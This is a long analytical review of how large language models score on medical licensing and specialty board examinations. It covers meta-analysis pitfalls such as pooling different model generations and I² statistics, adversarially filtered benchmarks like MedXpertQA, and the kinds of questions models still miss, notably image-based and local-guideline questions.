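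Without the images, the same models still scored 74.3, 70.3 and 71.6 percent, presumably because the patient's history and the answer options already narrow the choice. To test whether the models were using the images, the researchers replaced those in the 94 questions from the 2025 paper with images from other questions. Gemini answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 75, 73 and 69, so having the right images rather than none barely improved its score.

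Five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 examination scored between 65 and 83 percent on those 94 questions, compared with 88 percent for Gemini. The comparison is loose because the radiologists reconstructed their answers three months later from memory and notes. Gemini's score also overstates how reliable its written answers were. Two raters judged its description of the images poor in 13 of the 94 answers, and in seven of those 13 it described a lesion that did not exist.

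Japanese radiation oncologists first pass a general radiology board examination and then a narrower one in their own field. Kadoya, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy*, gave both to five models between July and October 2025, leaving out questions with images. Every model scored lower on the narrower examination. GPT-5 Pro fell from 95.6 to 90.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91.5 to 79.0, and Grok 4 from 79.9 to 63.9. They do not report switching off web search, and they credit part of ChatGPT's advantage to its access to recent information, so the models may have looked up information online during the examinations.

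### The scores side by side

The table lists the main results. "From August 2025" means that the newest model in the study, ChatGPT-5, appeared in that month.

| Examination | Items | Tested | Model scores (%) | Pass mark or doctors' scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology, UK (English) | 83 | April 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 94.0; Gemini Pro 94.0; Claude Opus 4.6 79.5 | Pass mark 55.5 |
| Neurology, US style (English) | 107 | From August 2025 | ChatGPT-5 84.1; GPT-4o 81.3; Gemini 2.5 77.6; GPT-4 68.2 | Residents 64.9 |
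| Anaesthesiology and intensive care (Polish) | 240 | December 2025 to February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6; Grok 3 83.3; DeepSeek R1 82.9; ChatGPT 5.2 82.1; Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.3 | Not stated |
| Cardiology (Polish) | 120 | From August 2025 | ChatGPT-5 79.2; ChatGPT-4 77.5 | Candidates 72.5 |
| Nephrology, board renewal | 209 | From August 2025 | GPT-5 87.6; Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.7; GPT-4o 69.9; Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.7 | – |
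| Emergency medicine (Turkish) | 50 | May to June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92.8; GPT-4o 89.2; Gemini Advanced 87.2 | Experienced specialists 87.0 |
| Urology, UK (English) | 240 | By May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro 82.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.3; GPT-5.2 76.1; Grok 4.1 70.4 | Pass mark 74 (indicative) |
| Hand surgery, European | 300 | October to November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro 85; Gemini 2.5 Pro 83; Claude Sonnet 4.5 81; Llama 3.3 74; ERNIE 4.5 Turbo 72 | Pass mark 75 (illustrative) |
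| Orthopaedics, US style (English) | 412 | From August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1; GPT-5 76.0 | Fifth-year residents 74.2–75.3 |
| Diagnostic radiology, with images (Japanese) | 327 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro 85.3; Claude Opus 4.5 76.8; GPT-5.1 74.6 | New specialists 65–83 on the 2025 paper |
| Radiation oncology (Japanese) | 236 | July to October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro 90.3; Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.0; ChatGPT-5 75.4; Grok 4 63.9 | Not stated |

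A pass is hard to interpret without the pass mark, which varies between examinations. Grok 4.1's score of 70.4 percent is below the urology pass mark but would exceed the neurology one by 15 points. Comparisons with doctors are more informative, and they show smaller leads than the headline scores suggest. ChatGPT-5 scored 19 points higher than Texas neurology residents but only seven points higher than Polish cardiology candidates, and GPT-5 scored one or two points higher than fifth-year orthopaedic residents.

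### What newer models gained

Newer models usually do better on the same questions, but the size of the improvement varies widely. On the 107 neurology questions, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 53.3 percent for GPT-3.5 to 68.2 for GPT-4 and 81.3 for GPT-4o, while ChatGPT-5 scored less than three points higher than GPT-4o. In nephrology, GPT-5 scored almost 18 points higher than GPT-4o. On the Polish cardiology questions, ChatGPT-5 answered only two more correctly than ChatGPT-4.

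The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more consistent. In *Performance of the Artificial Intelligence large language models*, a Brazilian study of surgical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 55.4 percent and GPT-4 scored 77.6 percent. Zong and colleagues reviewed studies of Chinese examinations. Where those studies reported a pass or fail, GPT-3.5 failed all 24 examinations and GPT-4 passed nine of ten. Scores in urology have also risen. Kafagi and colleagues cite an older study in which ChatGPT-3.5 scored 35 percent on the Fellowship examination, less than half of what GPT-5.2 scored on their own set of questions.

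Models improved later on image questions than on text questions. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* cites a test in which GPT-4 with vision scored 81.5 percent on text-only questions from an American radiology in-training examination and 47.8 percent on questions with images. In the orthopaedic study, the gap was 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8 for GPT-5. On the Japanese radiology boards, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, a model from November 2023, scored 45 percent in an earlier study by Miki and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro, released two years later, scored 40 points higher.

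A higher version number doesn't guarantee a higher score, partly because the settings matter. ChatGPT 5.2 did surprisingly badly in the Polish anaesthesiology study. On the spring 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 14 questions that ChatGPT missed, and ChatGPT correctly answered none that Gemini missed. That split is very unlikely to be luck, though Wojtas and colleagues call the comparison fragile because the numbers are small. They ran the models through the API at default settings. Miki and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 does not reason by default through the API, and they switched reasoning on. If GPT-5.2 has the same default, the Polish study tested it with reasoning switched off.

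The size of that effect probably depends on the examination. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gave GPT-5.2 the same 193 questions for the MRCP Part 1, a British examination in general internal medicine, with and without extended reasoning. The model scored 94.8 percent without reasoning, which left little room for improvement, and 97.2 percent with it.

### Which specialties are hardest?

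Scores from different studies are hard to compare by specialty because the models and examinations also differ, so it is more useful to follow one model through several tests in the same country. On Japan's general licensing examination, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports 97.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model scored 91.5 percent on the general radiology boards without images and 79.0 percent on the radiation oncology boards. An early version of it scored 70.9 percent on the diagnostic radiology boards with images. Grok 4's score dropped further, from above 95 percent on the licensing examination to 63.9 percent in radiation oncology. These models have learned general medicine better than specialist medicine.

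GPT-4, an older model, shows a similar spread of scores on Chinese examinations. It scored 58 percent on 100 questions in ultrasound medicine, below the pass mark of 60, and 73.5 percent on 600 questions in critical care. On the Chinese licensing examination, it scored between 65 and 84 percent, depending on the study. The newer GPT-4o scored 79.3 percent in radiation oncology.

Models also score poorly in radiology when one examination covers many specialties. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four models whose weights anyone can download on questions from Spain's MIR examination. Among the 18 specialties with at least ten questions, radiology and nuclear medicine was the hardest for three of the four models, with scores between 47 and 68 percent.

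But the ranking of specialties is not fixed, because the choice of questions can affect scores more than the choice of specialty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90 percent on the 100 questions in *Large language models in radiology exams*, a Turkish study in which third-year residents averaged 75.8 percent. That is 19 points above its score on the Japanese radiology boards. Neurology scores vary even more. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a deliberately difficult set of questions about patients whom standard guidelines do not cover, GPT-5.2 scored 23.5 percent in neurology and 72.7 percent in obstetrics and gynaecology.

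There is less evidence for paediatrics and psychiatry. The low scores in paediatric urology suggest that models may be weaker in paediatrics, which was also one of GPT-4o's weaker subjects in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, with seven of ten questions correct. On the Spanish questions for open models, the smallest model scored 54 percent in paediatrics, but the other three scored 76 to 78 percent, so these results don't suggest a general weakness. In psychiatry, Çelik, Özer and colleagues compared nine models because most earlier studies had concentrated on general medicine.

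### Language and local rules

Older models lost many marks when an examination was not in English. In one study that Zong and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 scored 56 percent on 100 questions from the Chinese licensing examination and 76 percent on 100 in English translation. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4, which scored 84 and 86 percent on the same two sets. Another study found a five-point gap for GPT-4 on 160 questions. The newest models' scores above 95 percent on Japan's licensing examination leave little room for such a gap there.

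A single word can still lead models to a wrong answer. In left-sided breast cancer, patients may hold their breath after breathing in, which moves the heart away from the radiation beam. One Japanese question included a false statement recommending that they hold it after breathing out. All five models in the study by Kadoya and colleagues treated the statement as correct. The researchers suspect that the models confused the Japanese words for inhaled and exhaled air, which differ by one character.

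Local rules may now be a bigger obstacle than language. Kadoya and colleagues also tested the five models on Japan's examination for medical physicists, who plan and check radiation doses. Four of the five did worst in the category that covers radiation law, official recommendations and medical ethics. ChatGPT-5 scored 65.0 percent in that category and 88.0 percent overall. GPT-5 Pro was the exception, scoring 97.5 percent in the category. Similarly, in the hand surgery study, some of the statements that nearly all ten models got wrong concerned European practices that differ from American ones. Güler and colleagues suspect that the models' training texts contain too little about the European practices.

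### How old are the models tested?

A paper's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its results. The Turkish emergency medicine study appeared in May 2026, but its researchers used the models in May and June 2024. *Performance of large language models* (Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also published in May 2026, reports scores on an American practice examination in radiation biology for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, which date from 2022 and 2023.

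Other researchers published much faster. Cho and Sekaran published their neurology results 12 weeks after testing, and Miki and colleagues took about four months. But a recent test may still use an older model. When Wojtas and colleagues began testing Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025, Google had already released Gemini 3 Pro.

None of the specialty studies above tested the newest models that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran on general medical benchmarks, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newest OpenAI model in the specialty studies is ChatGPT 5.5. Current models would probably score higher on most of the same exams, especially the narrow ones, where the older models had the most room to improve. Researchers cannot always repeat the old tests for comparison. Miki and colleagues wanted to rerun their questions in January 2026, but Google had already withdrawn the version of Gemini 2.5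 Pro they had used as a baseline.

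## Why do so many reported scores sit near 70 percent?

Many of these figures are averages over models of very different ability, and few of the individual results are close to 70 percent. A single study can also report a score near 70 percent because it tested an old or small model, chose hard questions, applied strict scoring rules, or used a test that imitates clinical work. Quite different models can therefore receive the same score.

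### An average of two generations

The 72 percent that Xie, Zhang and Xiao cite comes from *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025). This meta-analysis combined 63 results from 36 studies published in 2023 and 2024 into a weighted average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 70 to 75 percent.

Two OpenAI models produced most of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, supplied 23 and averaged 60 percent. GPT-4 supplied 30 and averaged 81 percent. Together they give

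> (23 × 60 + 30 × 81) / 53 = 71.9

The other ten results, from Bing, Claude and Google's Bard and Gemini, bring the figure to 72.4 percent. Counting each result equally comes this close to the statistical model's estimate because the results differ so widely that the model gives a study of 2,700 questions barely more weight than one of 95.

The average is not typical of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Only two of the 23 GPT-3.5 results reach 70 percent, and only three of the 30 GPT-4 results fall below it. All 63 results range from 43 to 90 percent, and six lie between 70 and 75. The confidence interval measures the precision of the average and is a poor guide to what any one model will score. The average also depends on what researchers happened to test, and would have been 79 percent without the GPT-3.5 results.

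Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, pooled 120 results from 41 studies. When they removed each study in turn, the average stayed between 73.7 and 74.2 percent, which they take as a sign of robustness. But removing one study hardly changes the mix of models, and the models' scores differ widely. GPT-3.5 averaged 56.3 percent over 32 results, GPT-4 82.7 percent over 45 and GPT-4o 89.4 percent over 12. Weighted by number of results, the three average 74.1 percent, which is well above GPT-3.5's average and well below those of the other two.

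### What I² measures

Meta-analyses usually report a statistic called I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between studies and not from chance in which questions each one used. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*, treat anything above 75 percent as substantial. For *k* results, each with a score *x* and a standard error *s*, the calculation is

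> *Q* = sum of (*x* − *m*)² / *s*²
>
> I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

where *m* is the average weighted by precision. If chance were the only source of variation, *Q* would be about *k* − 1 and I² would be near zero.

Suppose GPT-3.5 scores 60 percent in one study and GPT-4 scores 81 percent in another, each on 600 questions. The standard errors are 2.0 and 1.6 points. With two results, *Q* is the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors, 441/6.56, or about 67. I² is then 66/67, or 98.5 percent. Mixing two model generations is enough to produce an I² close to the 99 percent that Nouri and colleagues report.

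But a high I² doesn't show how large the differences are. Scores of 81 and 84 percent on 5,000 questions each would give an I² of 94 percent, because chance causes little variation in scores on so many questions. The published values are also sometimes wrong. Nouri and colleagues list an I² of 99 percent for every kind of model, including Bing, but the formula above gives about 82 percent for Bing's four published scores.

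Kasagga and colleagues tried to find out why scores vary between studies. The model and the examination together explained 89 percent of the differences, yet I², the share of variation not due to chance, was still 88 percent for what remained. Both figures can be right because chance contributed so little variation to begin with. If the original differences between studies amount to 100 units of variance, the initial I² of 98.6 percent implies that chance added about 1.4 units. Explaining 89 of the 100 units leaves 11, which is still almost 90 percent of the remaining 12.4.

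Scores also depend considerably on the examination. With the model held constant, they were 7.7 points lower on the Chinese licensing examination than on the USMLE and 7.1 points higher on the German one. That puts GPT-4 at about 75 percent in China and 90 percent in Germany. A pooled mean is useful when studies estimate roughly the same quantity, such as the effect of one drug at one dose. Here it estimates the result of a typical published test, which doesn't help anyone choose a model.

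### When subgroups mislead

Splitting the results into groups doesn't help if the groups contain different models. Nouri and colleagues found that pooled accuracy was 78 percent on question sets with both text and images and 71 percent on text-only sets, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). They conclude that including images improved accuracy. That would be surprising, because GPT-4 with vision scored 34 points lower on image questions than on text questions in the American radiology test mentioned earlier, and GPT-3.5 cannot read images at all.

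The studies' own list of models explains part of the gap.

| Question sets | Results | From GPT-4 | From GPT-3.5 | Pooled accuracy | Expected from the mix of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 16 | 9 | 4 | 78% | 74.5% |
| Text only | 47 | 21 | 19 | 71% | 71.6% |

The last column assumes that each model scores its overall average on every format. Under that assumption, the mix of models alone accounts for about three of the seven points. The choice of examination probably accounts for some of the rest, since five of the 16 results in the first row come from the German licensing examination, where models do well. The lowest of the nine GPT-4 scores in that row, 68 percent, comes from a study of GPT-4V, the version that can read images.

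A fair comparison of image and text questions requires testing the same model on both. Cheverko and colleagues excluded image questions from their analysis where they could, but they note that the few anatomy studies that included them consistently found lower accuracy on images than on text.

The ranking of languages also mixes results from different models. Polish came last in the analysis by Nouri and colleagues, at 62 percent, but four of its six results came from GPT-3.5. When Kasagga and colleagues adjusted for the model, Polish no longer differed significantly from English, while German kept its lead. Nouri and colleagues also infer that contamination had only a limited effect, because scores were similar on public question sets (73 percent) and internal examinations (71 percent). That comparison doesn't hold the model constant either, so it can't establish how much contamination affected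 the scores.

### Old models in new reviews

Cheverko and colleagues avoided much of this by pooling results separately for each model generation. The 41 articles they reviewed tested models on basic medical science at the level of USMLE Step 1. Average accuracy was 59.3 percent for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 81.9 percent for GPT-4, and 90.1 percent for the models from GPT-4o to o1. Model version explained 54.9 percent of the variance in accuracy. The type of question, the form of its text, its source and the chance that a model could find it online each explained no more than 3 percent. Language could not contribute because the team had excluded questions in languages other than English.

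The newest group of models answered 90 percent of questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 59 percent, so the newest models were about one and a half times as likely to be right. The paper describes them as more than six times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The newest models gave about nine right answers for every wrong one, while GPT-3.5 gave about one and a half.

Nursing examinations show the same pattern. *Performance of Large Language Models in Nursing Licensure Examinations* pooled 12 studies and found an overall score of 69.6 percent, with an I² of 98 percent. In the six studies that compared them, GPT-3.5 scored 60.4 percent and GPT-4 scored 77.2 percent. The best of the newer and specially adapted models reached 93.6 percent.

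| Meta-analysis | Search ended | All models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Later OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouri and colleagues | February 2025 | 72% | 60% | 81% | – |
| *Performance of Large Language Models in Nursing Licensure Examinations* | June 2025 | 69.6% | 60.4% | 77.2% | – |
| Kasagga and colleagues | June 2025 | About 74% | 56.3% | 82.7% | GPT-4o 89.4%; o1 95.4% |
| Cheverko and colleagues | August 2025 | – | 59.3% (with GPT-3) | 81.9% | GPT-4o to o1 90.1% |

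The 95.4 percent figure for o1 is based on only two results. The columns also do not fully separate the models, since the highest GPT-4 score in the list by Nouri and colleagues, 90 percent, comes from a paper with GPT-4o in its title.

Publication delay keeps older models in the reported scores, and the delay is longer for reviews than for single studies. A review can include a study only after a journal has published it, and the review must then be published too. Nouri and colleagues ended their search in February 2025 and published in November. Cheverko and colleagues also took nine and a half months between search and publication, from August 2025 to May 2026. The newest OpenAI model in their review was o1, from December 2024, although Cho and Sekaran had tested ChatGPT 5.5 a month before the review appeared. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*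 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 168 studies but no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o.

All of these searches ended before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. When a 2026 article cites the pooled 72 percent, that figure mostly reflects two models from 2022 and 2023. The search date and the list of models are the details to look for in a meta-analysis.

### Tests built to be hard

Some recent scores near 70 percent come from strong models on single tests, so neither averaging nor the use of older models explains them. The clearest case is *MedXpertQA*, which Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed because the best models were already scoring about 96 percent on MedQA. It has text and image parts, with questions from American licensing examinations, 17 specialty boards and other sources.

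For the text part, the team began with 26,675 questions and first discarded the easy ones, using records of how people had answered. They measured difficulty with the Brier score, here the average squared gap between the share of people who chose each option and the ideal result, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If 80 percent choose the right answer out of five and 5 percent choose each of the others, the score is (0.2² + 4 × 0.05²)/5, or 0.01. The score is higher when candidates are more divided. This step left 5,013 questions.

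The team then removed questions that were easy for existing models, a step called adversarial filtering. Eight models attempted each question, and the team dropped it if any of the more basic ones answered correctly in all four of its attempts. This left 2,612 questions. After removing near-duplicates and having licensed doctors review the rest, the team kept 2,455, or 9 percent of the original pool.

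Filtering out questions that a model reliably answers correctly automatically lowers its score. Suppose a model answers 8,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, including 7,500 that it never misses. If the test's designers remove those 7,500, the model gets 1,000 of the remaining 2,500 right. Its score falls from 85 to 40 percent, although the model has not changed.

To make the choice harder, Zuo and colleagues then removed wrong options that few people had picked and had language models write more plausible ones, until each text question had ten options. Random guessing scores 10 percent on these questions, so correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70 percent to 67 percent, compared with 60 percent on a four-option test.

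At first, GPT-4o scored 30.4 percent on the text questions and o1 scored 44.7. Students and trainees preparing for licensing examinations averaged 42.6 percent, but this is a weak comparison because they answered the original questions, without the added options, and the filter was designed to keep questions that people tended to get wrong. The o1 score comes from a tenth of the questions, so it is uncertain by about six points either way.

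Newer models score much higher. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Google's models on MedXpertQA and the older MedQA.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA, text |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 69.1% | 16.4% |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 85.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1% | 78.2% |

MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small model that anyone can download, scores 69 percent on MedQA, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 68 percent on MedXpertQA, a harder test. The scores are close because the tests differ in difficulty. On the same questions, the two models are 25 points apart on MedQA and 51 points apart on MedXpertQA.

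Developers run the test differently. Google ran each question once, with the Gemini models at their default settings. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* specifies the highest reasoning effort for every model. For competitors' models, Meta reports the higher of the competitor's published score and its own rerun. A difference of a few points between two companies' figures may therefore reflect the settings. Public rankings can also be out of date. o1 is still first on the benchmark's own leaderboard, MedXpertQA (2025), at 44.7 percent, more than 33 points below Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro.

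Once models score well on a test, test makers can write harder or newer questions. Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, added private questions to the image part of MedXpertQA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5 percent on the original public benchmark and 64.7 percent on the extended one. Claude Opus 5 fell from 79.8 to 64.1 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5 to 62.7. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen the public ones in training. Either way, some of the strongest models of 2026 again score in the sixties. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because Zuo and colleagues filtered the image questions less strictly and gave them only five options.

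### Is 70 percent a ceiling?

Another possible explanation for all these figures is that programs trained on text can answer no more than about 70 percent of medical questions correctly. If so, newer models' scores on a fixed set of questions should level off near 70 percent.

Scores have not levelled off near 70 percent. GPT-4 was already well above that level on MedQA in 2023. On the text part of MedXpertQA, the top score rose from 44.7 percent with o1 to 78.2 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released less than a year later. The specialty examinations discussed earlier show the same pattern. The pooled average has also risen. Nouri and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found an average of 61 percent across all models, 11 points below their own result. They attribute the difference partly to better models and partly to method.

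Some current models still score well below 90 percent. When Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026, the weakest scored 67.5 percent on MedQA. A new study that reports 70 percent on such questions may have tested one of the weaker current models, in which case its result is little evidence of how well the strongest perform.

Scores on one of their benchmarks, PubMedQA, do seem to have reached a ceiling. Its questions are drawn from research articles, and the fourteen models all scored between 74.8 and 81.6 percent. GPT-4 had scored 81.2 percent in 2023, so the best score rose by only 0.4 points in three years. Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro is only slightly higher, at 82.2 percent. But this plateau is near 82 percent, not 70, and models kept improving on MedQA and MedMCQA over the same years. The cause is more likely to be something in PubMedQA itself, such as questions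 that stay hard for every model or answers that experts would dispute.

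## Which questions do models still get wrong?

The strongest models now miss about one question in twenty on many written examinations, and they do worst on questions with images. Other errors concern national guidelines or what a doctor should do next. In a few cases the model is right and the official answer is wrong. Two studies from 2026, one Spanish and one Brazilian, examine these errors question by question.

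### Four Spanish examinations

Spain selects graduates for specialist training through parallel examinations in medicine (the MIR), nursing (EIR), psychology (PIR) and pharmacy (FIR). In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 839 valid four-option questions from the January 2026 examinations. They tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and three Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). Each answered the questions once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt to answer as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations. GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt did best, answering 795 questions (94.8 percent) correctly.

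| Examination | Items | GPT-5.2, high effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 65.3% |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.5% | 85.5% | 55.9% |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.4% | 82.4% | – |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 97.1% | 84.0% | 61.3% |

The team had complete data from candidates and models for 828 questions. All 12 configurations answered 668 of these correctly (80.7 percent), and all 12 missed ten.

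The study's design partly explains the low nursing score. The researchers supplied the images for the medical paper but not for nursing and pharmacy, because their automated system sent only text. Ten of the 11 questions without complete data were nursing questions with an image. GPT-5.2 at high effort got only one of those 11 right, so at least nine of its 44 errors were on questions whose image it did not receive. Without those ten nursing questions, its nursing score would be at least 94 percent.

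### Reading a model's score like a candidate's

For each question, García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), close to the 0.36 in the Polish anaesthesiology study. The ordinary correlation was 0.42. Squaring it shows that differences in difficulty for candidates account for only about 18 percent of the variation in difficulty for models.

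Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the 668 questions that every configuration answered correctly can't be ranked by difficulty for the models. To allow for this, the team simulated models for which the order of question difficulty was the same as for people, but which were uniformly better on every question. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, and none of its 2,000 runs produced one as low as 0.40. Missing images probably lowered the correlation too, since about 12 percent of the models' errors were on questions with images that only the candidates could see. But missing images can't fully explain the low correlation, because it was lowest (0.30) in medicine, where the models had every image.

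The Spanish results support only part of a plan to have staff check a model on difficult cases and trust it on routine ones. A hospital might adopt this plan if it read a model's 95 percent as it would a candidate's and expected the errors to fall on the questions that doctors find hardest. Every configuration was always right on the tenth of questions that candidates found easiest. No question that at least 80 percent of candidates answered correctly was missed by more than half of the configurations.

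Beyond the easiest questions, how hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. On 147 questions, the answer that candidates chose most often was wrong. The models averaged 79.5 percent on those questions and 96.2 percent on the rest, but the rest are so numerous that they account for about 46 percent of the models' errors. A hospital that checked only the kinds of question that doctors tend to get wrong would miss nearly half of the models' mistakes. It would also check many correct answers, because all 12 configurations were right on 147 questions that most candidates missed (a different set of the same size), compared with the 51 that the simulation had predicted.

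The correlation also affects what a pass means. If a model tends to get different questions wrong than doctors do, the Angoff judges' estimates for a borderline doctor describe it poorly, so a model that reaches the pass mark may not resemble a doctor who just passes.

### Questions with images

On the medical paper, where the models received the images, the 12 configurations averaged 89.9 percent on the 24 image questions and 96.6 percent on the others. After adjustment for how hard candidates found the questions, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high when a question had an image (odds ratio 0.33, 95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). On the nursing and pharmacy papers, where the images were missing, accuracy was 71.2 percent on image questions and 95.1 percent on the rest, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.11.

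The weaker configurations made most of those errors on the medical paper. *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues, 2026) reports that several configurations, including GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered all 24 image questions correctly. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 scored only 26 percent in English and 13 percent in Spanish on the 23 image questions of the 2022 paper, which is no better than guessing. But a perfect score on 24 questions does not prove that a model can read medical images, because the text alone is often enough to answer the questions.

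The gap between written and image questions is much larger in radiology, where more depends on the image. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept images on the 2022 American in-training examination, which has 42 written questions and 64 with images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.2 percent on the written questions and 64.1 percent on those with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.9 and 46.9 percent. No model scored above 60 percent in musculoskeletal imaging, the weakest subject, although it had only ten questions. Gemini 3 Pro did far better on the Japanese radiology boards, scoring 85 percent, so the size of the gap depends on the examination and perhaps on the model's settings.

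Difficult radiology explains only part of the models' trouble with images. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, Bakhsh and Ageely (2026) tested seven models in August and September 2025 on new questions written for fourth-year medical students. The models averaged 95.2 percent on 60 text questions and 64.5 percent on 60 image questions. DeepSeek V3.1 matched ChatGPT-4o on the image questions with 40 correct, although Huang and colleagues class the next DeepSeek version as a text-only model. If DeepSeek V3.1 also could not read images, then many of these questions could be answered from the wording alone, and the models' weakness with images is larger than the scores suggest.

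Models also get questions wrong about images other than scans. In *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions*, ChatGPT did relatively badly on tables and graphs, while DeepSeek did badly on those and on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

Specialists still clearly outperformed models on deliberately hard cases in late 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 cases that had to be diagnosed from images. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30 percent. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that this newer model scored higher than the trainees on the same cases. A second version of the test has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a technology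 news site, many of the 16 models tested gave wrong findings with full confidence.

### Misreading the image or misusing it

A model can fail an image question because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly from a correct reading. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) tested these explanations on cases with several images each. The best score was 57.2 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers added expert-written descriptions of the images, accuracy rose substantially across models, so the models could evidently use the findings once they were put into words.

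Two medical experts also checked 202 steps of written reasoning from 50 of these cases. They found errors in 44 steps, and 34 of these were misreadings of an image. This supports the same explanation, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The paper attributes this to a "medical perception bottleneck", meaning that models struggle to link the subtle, specialised details in medical images to the text. Its experiments suggest that misreading an image harms step-by-step answers more than direct ones.

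It is less certain where in the model the detail gets lost. *MedProb* (2026) looked for correct answers inside models with a linear probe, a simple program that tries to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. When the probe succeeds but the written reply is wrong, the model had the information but did not use it. Both failed on some questions, including ones that involved distinguishing brain lesions with and without a bright ring on a scan, and interpreting complex tissue structure under a microscope. *MedProb* concludes that the models never encoded the necessary detail. That is plausible, but a simple probe that reads one layer at a time could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

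### Mistakes that several models share

da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, looked for errors that models have in common. They gave ten models the 2026 examination, known as ENAMED, which has 99 valid questions in Portuguese. Each model took it five times, with the questions and options in a new order each time. Charcot, a Brazilian medical product from the company Voa Health, scored highest with 97.0 percent. GPT-5 scored 94.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9 percent and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, 73.7 percent.

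The team flagged a question if at least three models chose the same wrong option in all five runs. Nine questions qualified, and on five of them at least seven models agreed. A preference for a particular letter cannot explain the agreement, because the options changed position between runs.

| Subject of the question | Models that agreed | The disagreement with the official answer |
|---|---|---|
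| Health knowledge in Indigenous communities | 10 of 10 | The examiners later adopted the models' answer |
| Fluid around the lung, probably from tuberculosis | 8 of 10 | GPT-5 and Gemini favoured a CT scan and a chest drain; the expected answer was ultrasound and a needle sample |
| Tuberculosis in a patient who had abandoned treatment | 7 of 10 | Several models restarted standard treatment or repeated a rapid test; the official answer called for a culture and drug-sensitivity testing |
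| A short child | 7 of 10 | GPT-5 and Gemini diagnosed delayed growth and puberty; the official answer was inherited short stature |
| Criteria for a high-risk pregnancy | 7 of 10 | Most models chose twins with separate placentas; the official answer was malaria in the third trimester |

Both tuberculosis questions are about the next step in management. Such questions can be hard because a doctor might reasonably do several of the options at some point, and the candidate must know which comes first. How to treat a patient who has abandoned treatment also depends on recommendations from Brazil's Ministry of Health, which Charcot followed in every run. These examples resemble the earlier errors on Japanese radiation law and European hand surgery, but they are too few to show how often models get next steps or local rules wrong.

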